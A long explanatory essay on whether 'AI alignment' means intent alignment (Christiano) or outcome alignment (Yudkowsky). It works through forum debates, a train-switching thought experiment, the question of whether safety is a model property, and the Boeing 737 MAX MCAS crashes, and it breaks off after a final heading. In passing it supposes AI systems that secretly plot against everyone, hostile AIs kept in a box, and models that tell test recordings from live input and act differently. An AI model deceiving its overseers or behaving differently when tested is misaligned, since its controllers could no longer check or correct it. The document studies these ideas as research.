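# Pivotal acts and the scope of AI alignment

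## The two meanings of alignment and where they came from

AI alignment is a research field that aims to make AI systems act as people want them to. It began with the worry that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might pursue ends of its own and that people might be unable to stop it. Most researchers in the field share that worry, but they disagree about what "aligned" means. Some call an AI aligned if switching it on is a good idea, all things considered. Others call it aligned if it is trying to do what the person in charge of it wants, whether or not that person's aims are good.

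A short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers write, includes both views of alignment. It took place no later than May 2024 in the comments under the essay *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*. The essay argued that genetically enhanced humans could not keep up with AI, because nerve cells depend on slow chemical diffusion while an AI could produce a new generation of itself in weeks or months. One reader replied that smarter humans might still matter because they could solve alignment or agree on a ban, and that with alignment solved, biological brains would not have to compete. Another reader would accept this only if "alignment" also covered the risk of misuse, which this reader considered a different problem from how to "make this machine aligned with the interests of the person controlling it".

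Misuse is harm that an AI helps the people directing it to cause, and that they want or at least accept. The reader who had brought up alignment wanted the word to cover misuse too. In the reply, alignment is "whatever makes turning on an AI a good idea". The reply then discussed pivotal processes, which are changes that many people and institutions bring about over time and that are big enough to alter the long-run future. One example would be a ban on making GPUs, the chips that run AI, which could happen without any AI taking part.

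The objector called the definition pithy but thought it described the whole universe, when a definition of alignment should describe a property of the agent. If an AI switches trains between tracks and cannot see who is on them, whether it counts as aligned should not depend on whether someone happens to be standing there. The other reader replied that "good idea" is an ex ante judgement, based on what the designers have reason to believe when they turn the machine on rather than on how things turn out.

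The broad sense is now called outcome alignment. An AI is outcome-aligned if running it leads, or can be expected to lead, to good results in the world. The narrow sense is called intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned with its controller if it is trying to do what the controller wants. The controller is the person or body whose wishes the AI is meant to follow. People can disagree about who that is, since the company that trains a model, the customer who pays for it and the government that regulates it may all have a claim.

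### Why an AI might pursue the wrong thing

Both definitions respond to the same technical difficulty. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They run a neural network on many tasks, score what it does, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score depends only on behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims at high ratings will act alike as long as helping earns the ratings, so developers who watch only the behaviour cannot tell which they have. The score may also be a poor measure of what the developers care about, in which case training pushes the system in the wrong direction from the start. The usual comparison is with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but Paul Christiano (2018)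 points out in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that it would be a mistake to conclude that humans are motivated to maximise it.

Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, described the stakes in an interview with Daniel Filan in December 2021. In his stereotypical bad case, an AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips, humanity wants to flourish, and the future is some compromise between the two. If the AI is much more competent, the compromise will not favour humans. Filan asked why this would be so much worse than having a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair except for the numbers, because machines would be doing nearly all the important thinking. It would be as if there were ten bad employees for every human, with some of them in charge of the armies. He guessed that the risk of failing at alignment makes the future 10 or 20% worse in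 expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that people succeed. If alignment failed completely, he estimated that close to all of the future's value would be lost.

### Yudkowsky's definition

The reader who defended the "good idea" definition had heard it attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment years before the large AI companies did. The attribution is correct. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry on the reference site Arbital that he last updated in January 2017, begins by describing the subject as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". It then defines alignment more fully as the "overarching research topic" of how to build "sufficiently advanced machine intelligences" so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world".

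These two wordings differ slightly, which matters in hard cases. Running a machine can be a good idea given what its makers know and still produce bad outcomes. The first line of the entry therefore supports the ex ante reading that the forum reader defended, but the second, taken literally, does not.

Yudkowsky deliberately left the key terms open. He wrote that "advanced agent" and "good" were placeholders for complicated ideas that people were still debating. "Value" is also a placeholder, which the list of topics in Arbital's *AI alignment* describes as whatever future the speaker hopes for on behalf of intelligent life. The entry defines alignment as a broad field of study, which includes the question of how fast an AI might gain ability once it passes certain thresholds. The topics listed under it include arms races between AI developers. Readers have to infer from this what "aligned"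 means when it describes a particular machine. Presumably it means the sort of machine the field exists to produce.

Yudkowsky explained that the word "alignment" should suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket they have built. He preferred it to "control problem", which to him implied that the rocket already points the wrong way and someone has to wrestle with it. He also preferred it to "AI safety". Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because building a bridge already includes making it stay up, and he thought building an advanced AI should likewise include making the outcomes good.

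The rocket analogy, though, fits the narrow definition somewhat better than the broad one. The direction a rocket points is a property of the rocket itself. A well-aimed rocket can still blow up on the pad, or reach a target nobody should have sent it to, and the broad definition would count both as failures of alignment.

In the comments under *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, the reader who quoted the slogan suggested why the definition is so broad. Yudkowsky originally wanted an AI that would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and then act on that. For such an AI, "aligned" naturally means having the right values. He later turned to a more modest plan built on a task AI, which carries out limited jobs set by its users and has no open-ended goal of its own. (Arbital notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this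 kind of system a genie.) Its users would have it perform a pivotal act, a single action that makes a large positive difference to the long-run future, typically by ending the danger that anyone builds a catastrophic AI. The usual example is destroying the world's AI chips. A task AI need not share human values, so "aligned" had to mean something else, and the reader could see no shorter description of the goal than that turning the AI on should be a good idea. This is one forum reader's reconstruction, and the dates do not fit it neatly, since the broad definition and the entry on task AI appeared on the same site. But it does explain why people who think in terms of pivotal acts find the slogan natural.

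### Christiano's definition

In his post, first published on 7 April 2018, Christiano wrote that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H (here called the controller), when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Solving the alignment problem then means building powerful AI that is aligned with its operator. He immediately pointed out that this definition is much narrower than some others. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not deciding which thing is right.

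Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, or may know too little about the world to foresee a side effect or too little about H to realise that H would mind it. The assistant may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano does not count these as failures of alignment, because alignment on his account concerns the assistant's motives. He treats them as failures of competence, which is how well an AI understands the world and H's wishes and acts on that understanding.

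This only works on a particular reading of "trying to do what H wants", which Christiano specified using a pair of terms from philosophy. Suppose A goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Is A trying to do what H wants?

On the *de re* ("about the thing") reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. A is not trying to get oranges, so A is not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* ("about what is said") reading, the phrase describes A's aim as A might state it, which is to do whatever H wants. A is trying to do that, and got apples because it was honestly mistaken about how. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading, so he considers the assistant with the apples aligned.

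An assistant can also pass the *de re* test and fail the *de dicto* one, for example by buying oranges only because it loves oranges, with no thought of H. A practical way to tell the cases apart is to see how the assistant responds when it learns what H actually wants. An aligned assistant that had bought the wrong thing would go back to the shop, while the one that loves oranges would keep buying them even after H's tastes had changed.

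An aligned AI should also try to find out what H wants in the way H would want it to, so it has to judge whether to stop and ask. According to Christiano, that judgement depends on how much the decision matters to H, how confident the AI is, and how annoying the question would be. An AI that wrongly decides not to ask can still be aligned.

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued with Christiano about how large a mistake an AI could make and still count as aligned under Christiano's definition. Dai described an AI that works out what its user wants by a mostly reliable method, but never discovers that the user would object to "mindcrime", the creation of suffering minds inside its own computations, and creates them. Dai supposed that some errors about a person's values must be so severe that "trying to do what I want" no longer describes the AI, but he could not tell where the line fell,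 and Christiano had no formal definition that would settle it. Christiano judged that the AI in Dai's example has made a moral error but is still aligned. He considered an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone misaligned, because its secrecy shows it knows that nobody wants the plan carried out. He granted that an AI could in principle kill everyone while trying to do what its user wants, and thought any sensible definition would have to allow for that.

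In the post, Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise and hopes that a sharper concept lies behind it. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, because the training objective is a poor guide to the motive that results. He considers "what H wants" even more of a problem. Asking whether a system is aligned may be meaningless for very weak systems, since a program that cannot recognise H can hardly be for or against H.

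Christiano preferred the narrow sense because the broad one includes many problems that he thought much less urgent, and because those problems probably call for quite different techniques. He told Dai that if alignment means whatever leads to good long-term outcomes, it includes research into fundamental physics, since an AI that knew too little physics might cause a catastrophe in an experiment. Almost all work on risks to human survival would then count as alignment research, and the word would no longer identify a particular research problem. Dai objected that the narrow sense treats some problems he considered urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and defend them against manipulation by AI, as matters of competence, which makes them look optional. Christiano partly agreed. He said that it was bad to settle research priorities by definition, and that he should not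 have given lesser urgency as a reason. He still wanted a name for the narrower problem, so that people could discuss it separately and argue about how much it matters.

### How one word came to have two meanings

Before MIRI used the term "alignment", it called its subject "Friendly AI". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that "Friendly AI" was always supposed to cover the full technical problem of making powerful AI systems safe and aimable. But "friendliness" suggested that the only task was to load good values into a machine, so MIRI looked for a more neutral term that implied less.

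Two other terms were in use. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised "the control problem", which he explained through the principal–agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts on another's behalf to serve that person's interests. An AI project has one such problem between its sponsors and the people who carry it out, and another, which Bostrom calls the second principal–agent problem, between the humans and the AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had coined "value alignment problem" for the task of bringing an AI's preferences into line with human preferences, possibly idealised ones. Yudkowsky treats this as the main subproblem of alignment.

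Christiano at first followed Bostrom's terminology. He called his subject "AI control", named his blog after it, and kept "the alignment problem" for the question of how to build AI that shares human values. In 2017 Bensinger started an email thread among about a dozen people who used these words often. He proposed "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, and later clarified that he meant the second principal–agent problem. Several people disliked the sound of "control". Christiano had no strong feelings and went along with the others.

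Christiano did see a small difference in meaning between "the control problem" and "alignment". For him, the control problem is about coping with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator, and one way to cope is to lock the AI in a very secure box. Alignment is the approach of avoiding that difference in preferences in the first place. A hostile AI in a box that never fails is therefore controlled but, in Christiano's sense, misaligned. On the broad definition it might well count as aligned, provided that running it was a good idea.

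Bensinger and Christiano tell the rest of the story differently. Bensinger remembers MIRI coordinating with Russell to introduce "AI alignment" as a neutral replacement for "Friendly AI". But Russell, and later Christiano, meant something different by it, and MIRI apparently did not communicate with Russell well enough to prevent the clash. In Bensinger's account, the narrow sense then spread because Russell and Christiano promoted it. He denies that it was ever the word's obvious meaning, since two countries can be aligned for a while through circumstance, and the parts of an engine are aligned when they sit in the right places. Christiano says he adopted the word after someone from MIRI urged him to, with a definition that seemed to match the one proposed. He doubted that more than a few people used the broad sense in practice. He pointed to an early MIRI text that calls a system "aligned"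 if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered basically his own definition. He also observed that essentially all of MIRI's research fell within the narrow sense.

The documents support part of each man's account. Yudkowsky's entry dates from March 2015, two years before the email thread, so the broad sense was in print first, as Dai also insisted. But in the thread, Bensinger himself explained alignment as a principal–agent problem between humans and an AI, which is much narrower than everything that bears on whether running an AI turns out well. Christiano has since said that he probably misunderstood Bensinger, and a misunderstanding would explain most of what both men remember.

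The early MIRI text is weaker support than Christiano took it to be. He noted in passing that doing what the user wants is only one beneficial goal among others, but it is beneficial only if the user's wishes are benign. An AI that loyally helps a murderer is trying to do what its controller wants, but its goal is not beneficial. Bostrom's scheme has the same gap, because whatever goes wrong among the humans belongs to the first principal–agent problem. Equating alignment with the second therefore excludes misuse from alignment, as the objector on LessWrong wanted.

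Both senses are still in use. By 2021, when he spoke with Filan, Christiano was saying "intent alignment" when he wanted to be specific. Bensinger has given up on uniform usage and asks only that people specify intent or outcome alignment when the difference matters. Others have proposed finer distinctions. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to Christiano's 2018 definition in September 2026.

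## A train-switching AI that cannot see who is on the track

The AI in the objector's train example knows where every train in its network is, but it cannot detect anything else on the rails. Suppose it sends a train down an empty line on Monday, then sends one down the same line on Tuesday and kills a person walking there. The AI has done the same thing for the same reasons both times. The objector thought the death mattered. In the comments under *Digital brains beat biological ones because diffusion is too slow*, the objector wrote that making things better rather than worse is a real problem, but a much larger one than anything one could reasonably call "the alignment problem".

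The other reader replied with an ex ante interpretation of the slogan, which gives Monday and Tuesday the same verdict. This reader added that the slogan concerns only the decision to turn on an AI, not everything that makes the world better or worse.

### What the reply removes and what it leaves

An example with invented numbers shows how far this reply succeeds. Suppose running the AI for a day has a benefit of 10, and hitting a person has a harm of 5,000. If p is the chance that someone is on the track on a given day, the expected value of running the AI that day is 10 − 5,000p.

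On a quiet line where p is 0.001, the expected value is 10 − 5 = +5, so running the AI is a good idea. If someone turns up, the result is 10 − 5,000 = −4,990. On the ex ante reading, this was bad luck after a reasonable decision, and the AI still counts as aligned. The reply therefore answers the objection as stated.

If the same AI ran on a line beside a school, where children cut across the rails and p is 0.003, the expected value would be 10 − 15, or −5. Running the AI would be a bad idea and the AI would no longer be aligned, even though its software is the same. The answer changes at p = 0.002, and p depends on how children walk home. A fence that brought p back down to 0.001 would make the AI aligned again. The objector could therefore also complain that alignment should not depend on how often people are on the tracks.

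Whether the AI is aligned also depends on what the designers know. Suppose that p on the school line is 0.003, but the designers rely on an old survey that put it at 0.001. They have reason to expect +5 a day, so the AI is aligned until a new survey corrects the figure. One could tighten the definition by asking what the designers ought to have known, which would at least stop them from making an AI aligned by not checking the risk. But alignment would then depend on what a careful survey would have found, which is also not a fact about the AI.

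A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum essay, separated these questions with the example of a metal rod that someone wants to use in a car. In one case, the rod meets the safety standard for that part. In the other, the same rod exists in a world with no such standard. The commenter expected most people to agree that the car is exactly as safe in both cases, but thought that using the rod without the standard would be quite dumb. The standard gives the builder grounds for trusting the rod but doesn't make it stronger. Whether using the rod is a good idea depends on both the rod and the builder's evidence, and the same is true of turning on an AI.

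The question is still worth asking, because whoever decides whether to switch the AI on has to think about schools, fences and old surveys. But "aligned" in this sense describes a decision to run a particular machine in a particular place, and the objector wanted a word that describes the machine itself.

### A sensor that the AI ignores

Suppose the railway adds a camera that reliably spots people on the rails. If the AI holds the train whenever the camera shows someone, the railway loses only that day's benefit. A day on the school line is then worth 0.997 × 10, or 9.97, up from −5. If the AI sends the train even when the camera shows someone, the values stay at +5 on the quiet line and −5 on the school line.

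The ex ante calculation therefore gives the same score to an AI that cannot see people and an AI that sees them and carries on. On the quiet line, running either AI is better than running nothing.

Most people would judge these two machines very differently. The blind AI's behaviour is no evidence of how it would treat a person it could detect. The behaviour of the AI with the camera is evidence, though there is more than one way to explain it. The AI may never have learned that a certain pattern in the image is a person, or that the railway minds hitting people, in which case it lacks competence. Or it may have learned both while its training rewarded only punctuality. The test that Christiano's shopper with the apples suggested applies here too. Tell the AI what the image shows and what the railway wants, and see whether it now holds the train. If it still does not, it was never trying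 to do what the railway wanted. (The railway may also have told it to ignore the camera. In that case the AI is obeying, and the fault is the railway's.)

Engineers can run this test when the line is empty by feeding the AI a recording of someone on the track. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A glass in a cupboard is still fragile, because it would break if something struck it. Likewise, an AI that would send the train even if someone were on the track has that disposition when nobody is there. A definition based on what an agent would do, given various signals and instructions, comes much closer to what the objector asked for than one based on actual or expected results.

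Testing with recordings has limits, because engineers must choose which recordings to play, and an AI that can tell a recording from a live picture may respond differently to each. The blind AI may be neither aligned nor misaligned, since a program that turns train positions into switch settings cannot represent a person. Christiano suspected that it may be meaningless to ask whether very weak systems are aligned.

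### A change of controller

An AI is intent-aligned with somebody, so its intent alignment depends on something outside the AI, though not on who is on the rails. Suppose an owner who wants passenger trains to go first sells the railway to a company that wants freight to go first. If the AI keeps trying to do what the old owner wanted, it goes from being aligned with its controller to being misaligned, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

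A different AI might aim to serve whoever owns the railway. It would change its priorities as soon as it learned of the sale. Until then it would be mistaken about whom it was working for, but on Christiano's account it could still be aligned. Developers therefore have to decide whether the AI should serve a particular person or whoever holds a certain position.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) speculates about a more drastic case, in which an AI agent keeps running after the person it acted for has died or lost the keys to it. Nobody is left to notice or correct drift in its behaviour, while markets and hostile counterparties continue to shape it. Eventually the agent's behaviour no longer matches the objective its owner wrote. But when the owner dies, the agent has already lost the person whose wishes it was meant to follow, even though the agent itself has not yet changed. One could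 still call it aligned with its late owner, much as an executor can be faithful to a will, but it has nobody to ask when its instructions are unclear.

Neither definition describes only the agent, since even the objector's phrase, "aligned with the interests of the person controlling it", mentions a second party. But the broad definition depends on much more of the world. "Aligned" in the narrow sense works like "loyal". Once we specify to whom, only the agent and that person's wishes matter. The number of children near the line and the quality of the designers' survey matter only under the broad definition.

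Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, draws a stronger conclusion from a similar point. Singhal argues that when people say a model has "gone rogue", they mean that it has crossed a line that people drew, and that the same behaviour can be rogue under one policy and permitted under another. Singhal infers that rogueness is not a property of the model itself, and that much of the responsibility belongs to the people who produced its training data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it.

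The premise is true, but the inference goes too far if it means the model makes no difference. Whether a lorry is too tall for a bridge depends on the lorry as well as on the bridge and perhaps a careless engineer. Two models under the same policy can behave differently because one is trying to follow it and the other is not. Singhal grants that a model can be one cause of what happens without being the only one, and the narrow definition requires nothing more.

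### Imagining an AI with infinite computing power

If the trouble with the train case is the AI's ignorance, one might define alignment for an AI that is never ignorant. Wei Dai proposed something similar in his 2018 exchange with Christiano. He suggested calling an AI "X% Aligned" if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano understood this as a way to set aside problems unrelated to the AI's aims. For example, an AI that could work through every possible theory of physics would not accidentally destroy the world in an experiment.

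Christiano thought the device removed too much. If one AI has infinite computing power but its competitors don't, its users don't have to take risks, and most of the difficulties he wanted "alignment" to refer to also disappear. He thought developers could probably succeed by running software copies of human brains very fast, an approach quite unlike those he considered promising. Dai saw no problem in that, since such an AI also seems to fit Christiano's definition. He added that people could first agree on what alignment means in ideal conditions and then coin terms such as "feasibly aligned" for real ones.

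Christiano also objected that what an AI would do with infinite computing power is a poor guide to what it will do on a real computer. The definition would exclude mistakes caused by an imperfect understanding of human beings, though he considered such mistakes extremely important in practice. He proposed calling the ideal property "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned" for AI systems as people build them. In his rough version, an AI is asymptotically aligned if it would make the best decisions by its operator's preferences, given infinite computing power and perfect information about the operator, including what the operator knows about the world. He used "preferences" as a placeholder for a concept that nobody had yet defined.

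Dai answered the point about mistakes well by pointing out that Christiano had already counted the AI that overlooks mindcrime as aligned. If such errors do not count against alignment, a definition that ignores them leaves out nothing Christiano wanted to include.

On the railway, neither version ensures that the AI knows whether someone is on the track. With enough computing power, an AI can draw every conclusion that its data support, but this AI only has data on the positions of trains. It might estimate how often people trespass, but it could not work out whether someone is there tonight. Christiano's version helps if a signalman has seen the walker, because the AI would then know what the signalman knows. If nobody has seen the walker and trespassers are rare, even an asymptotically aligned AI sends the train.

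A flawless train-switching AI with no aims beyond the railway would presumably score close to 0% on Dai's percentage scale, because it would achieve only a tiny share of the greatest value physically possible. An AI that destroyed everything would score about the same.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

A similar dispute about the word "safe" began in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. A language model can write a persuasive email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to click a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, not from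 the email itself. The model never sees that page, so the only sure way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Like the train-switching AI, the model lacks the crucial fact, but here somebody has deliberately withheld it.

Disinformation follows the same pattern. A model that refuses to write anything false can still summarise true news stories for someone who will add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

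They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. At first they also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They also favour checking accounts after the fact, because a user's purpose is clearer from hundreds of requests than from one.

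This argument is strongest when the user gives the model only a small part of the job. The same essay describes hypothetical AI systems that scan social media profiles, write the phishing email, take over the account, steal the data and hide the traces. A system that did all of this would have the context that the email writer lacked, and one could reasonably ask whether it should have refused. As people give AI agents more tools and longer tasks, lack of context becomes a weaker excuse, though an attacker can still split a task into parts that look innocent.

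Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model and sometimes at the level of the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The practical disagreement is small, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said that aligning models is not useless. But O'Keefe had changed the question from what safety depends on to where people should intervene. The railway can make the school line safer by training the AI to respond to the camera or by building a fence, but even if training is cheaper, how dangerous the line is still depends on the children.

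Safety engineers have long judged a product in the setting where people use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it needs limits on how hard it can push against frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory the most important precaution may be a way to turn off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

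The distinction the LessWrong objector wanted resembles one that *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) takes from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Reliability can be a property of a single component, while safety is a property of the whole system, including the people in it, and neither guarantees the other. The AI models that predict weather for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A face-recognition system can be highly accurate and still help someone with malicious intent marginalise a group of people.

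Intent alignment is like reliability in that it is a property of the component and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Outcome alignment is like safety. An international standard that Singhal cites defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The railway calculation multiplies these two quantities, so its result differs from one line to another.

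Engineers can assess a part on its own. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows for a "safety element out of context", which engineers analyse without knowing the vehicle it will go into. Given the figures above, engineers might conclude that the train-switching AI is worth running wherever p is below 0.002. This conclusion holds on both lines, and whoever installs the AI must find out what p is there. McDermid and colleagues warn that such analyses are difficult because engineers must consider every possible use. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that might go on each wheel, on the rear axle, or in some other arrangement, and covering all of these was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI has far more possible uses than a motor.

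The boundary between the AI and its surroundings is also not always clear. If engineers connect the camera directly to the trains' brakes, the switching software stays the same, but the whole machine now stops for people. *AI Safety* (2026) ties alignment failures to the model and how it interprets and pursues a goal, and treats weaknesses in the surrounding software, permissions or oversight as system-level failures. The boundary can move, however, because somebody may have to check a model and its safeguards together as one system.

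*Artificial Id* (2026) extends alignment itself to include the surroundings of agents that keep adapting as they run. Such an agent carries what it learns from one task to the next, so its learning signals, memory and authority are all part of its alignment. That seems reasonable for a train-switching AI that learns from experience. If the railway records delays but not near misses, the AI will learn to avoid delays.

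### Objectives, information and principals

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher LaCroix (2026) defines the alignment problem in a way that depends on a controller. LaCroix adapts the principal–agent problem from economics and treats alignment as a class of problems that can arise when a person, the principal, delegates a task to an AI. LaCroix sorts these problems along three axes. On the objectives axis, the goal that developers specify is a poor substitute for what the principal wants. On the information axis, the principal cannot properly observe, verify or understand what the AI does. On the principals axis, the AI matters to several people who want different things.

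All three play a part in predictive policing, where software advises the police on where to send officers. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so developers train the software on past arrests, which mostly record where the police have been. The software sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the prediction. The residents of those districts bear the consequences and have the least opportunity to inspect or correct the system.

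Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. In LaCroix's account, an AI with a perfectly specified objective can still be misaligned because nobody can effectively monitor or verify what it does. Christiano would say that such an AI may well be aligned and that its controller simply has no way to know. Here Christiano's usage seems clearer, because it keeps apart what the metal-rod example kept apart, namely what a thing is like and what its users know about it. (LaCroix's information axis also includes AI systems that behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training, which is a fact about the AI.)

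LaCroix is more persuasive about principals. A model can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another, so asking whether a complex system is aligned makes sense only if we specify with whom. LaCroix would ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. This fits a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different ends better than it fits the ignored camera, because once everyone with a say has agreed that trains should stop for people, getting the AI to stop them is an engineering problem.

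The person on the rails is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose the AI's objective is exactly right and neither the AI nor the railway knows anyone is there. If the railway is the only principal, there is no misalignment on any axis, and the death is an accident. But LaCroix also counts "stakeholders", meaning anyone the system affects, as principals. That makes the person on the rails a principal who knows something the AI does not.

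In *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book on the same theory, Nyrup (2026) objects to extending the theory this far. A child's death in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips is a grave injustice, but a core part of the injustice is that nobody gave her any role in delegating tasks to AI. The walker did not delegate anything to the train-switching AI either. Nyrup agrees that many problems in AI ethics arise when people delegate tasks to machines, but thinks that calling all of them "value alignment" stretches the term too far, and suggests reserving it for the objectives axis. Under that proposal, an AI that cannot see people is not misaligned as long as its objective is right. If the AI can recognise people but would send the train anyway because its objective rewards only punctuality, it is misaligned even when the line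 is empty.

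## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the place of honest mistakes

In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong offered a real counterpart to the train-switching AI that cannot see people. The Boeing 737 MAX carried flight-control software called MCAS, which helped cause two crashes that killed everyone on board. The writer argued that MCAS was nonetheless aligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted and failed when a faulty sensor gave it false information. The writer used the example to dispute the view that an aligned AI must be safe because nobody wants an AI to hurt anyone.

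### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and when its nose was high it handled differently from the aircraft pilots knew. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its body, but MCAS used only one.

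According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the first aircraft to crash on 28 October 2018. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding with them, recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day a new crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

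On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor, and complained that the Ethiopian investigators had left its evidence for this out of their final report.

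The LessWrong writer described these events accurately, but held that MCAS did exactly what its designers wanted, in a particularly unlikely situation that was not exactly their fault. Investigators were much harder on the design. Indonesia's transport safety committee called it "inadequate", according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*, and listed reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, listed the single sensor first among the safety issues in its *737 RTS Summary* (2022), followed by the repeated activations. The House committee concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements.

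Boeing also had evidence that a pilot might react too slowly. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about flight simulator tests. One test pilot had dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another had taken more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether they should assume that not all pilots would recognise the fault quickly enough. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing about the slow pilot, or that the system relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

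### Whether MCAS was trying to do anything

Some readers objected that MCAS is not an AI. The writer replied that Boeing could have built the same system with a neural network. That is true, but it does not settle whether "trying to do what its designers want" describes MCAS. MCAS was a rule for moving the tail in response to a sensor reading. It contained no representation of Boeing, the pilots or what either wanted, and neither would a neural network that had learned the same rule. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who defended Christiano's definition in 2018, made the same point about a program that recognises handwritten digits.

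The test that worked for the shopper with the apples was to tell the assistant what its controller wants and see what it does. That test can't be used on MCAS, because the closest the pilots could come to telling it what they wanted was to pull the nose back up, which they did repeatedly. Gates, Miletich and colleagues, reporting for The Seattle Times, found that the system could reset itself each time a pilot responded, and that Boeing's safety analysis had failed to account for this. MCAS had no way to treat the crew's actions as a reason for anything. A human co-pilot who pushed the nose down 20 times against the captain's efforts might still sincerely believe that the aircraft was about to stall, but each time the captain resisted, he would have had a reason to doubt it.

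A commenter on the LessWrong argument distinguished between a system doing what its designers programmed it to do and doing what they wanted. MCAS did what it was programmed to do, at least roughly. Boeing's later redesign is good evidence of what the company wanted. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures Boeing FAA and Crew* (2019) reports that the new software compares both sensors, activates only if they agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can overcome with the control column. Presumably Boeing would have wanted all of this in 2017 if its managers had understood the danger.

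The LessWrong writer considered the objection that the designers would not have wanted MCAS to act on bad data. The writer replied that this confuses trying to do what people want with actually doing it, and that actually doing it is closer to safety than to alignment. This is a fair use of Christiano's definition for an agent that has motives. But MCAS was a rule and had no beliefs about its designers' purpose. People made all the mistakes about what Boeing wanted and how pilots would behave, including the engineers' wrong belief that the rule would serve their purpose.

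Another commenter pointed out that if a car counts as an aligned system that kills people, then so does nearly every machine with any physical power, and the claim that "aligned systems kill people" should surprise nobody. Suppose instead that Boeing had replaced MCAS with an AI that understood stalls, knew that Boeing and the crew wanted the aircraft to stay in the air, and cared about nothing else. Suppose also that it received a single false reading and had no other information. If it lowered the nose once, it would be aligned on Christiano's definition, and the mistake would be an honest one.

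### Where the system ends

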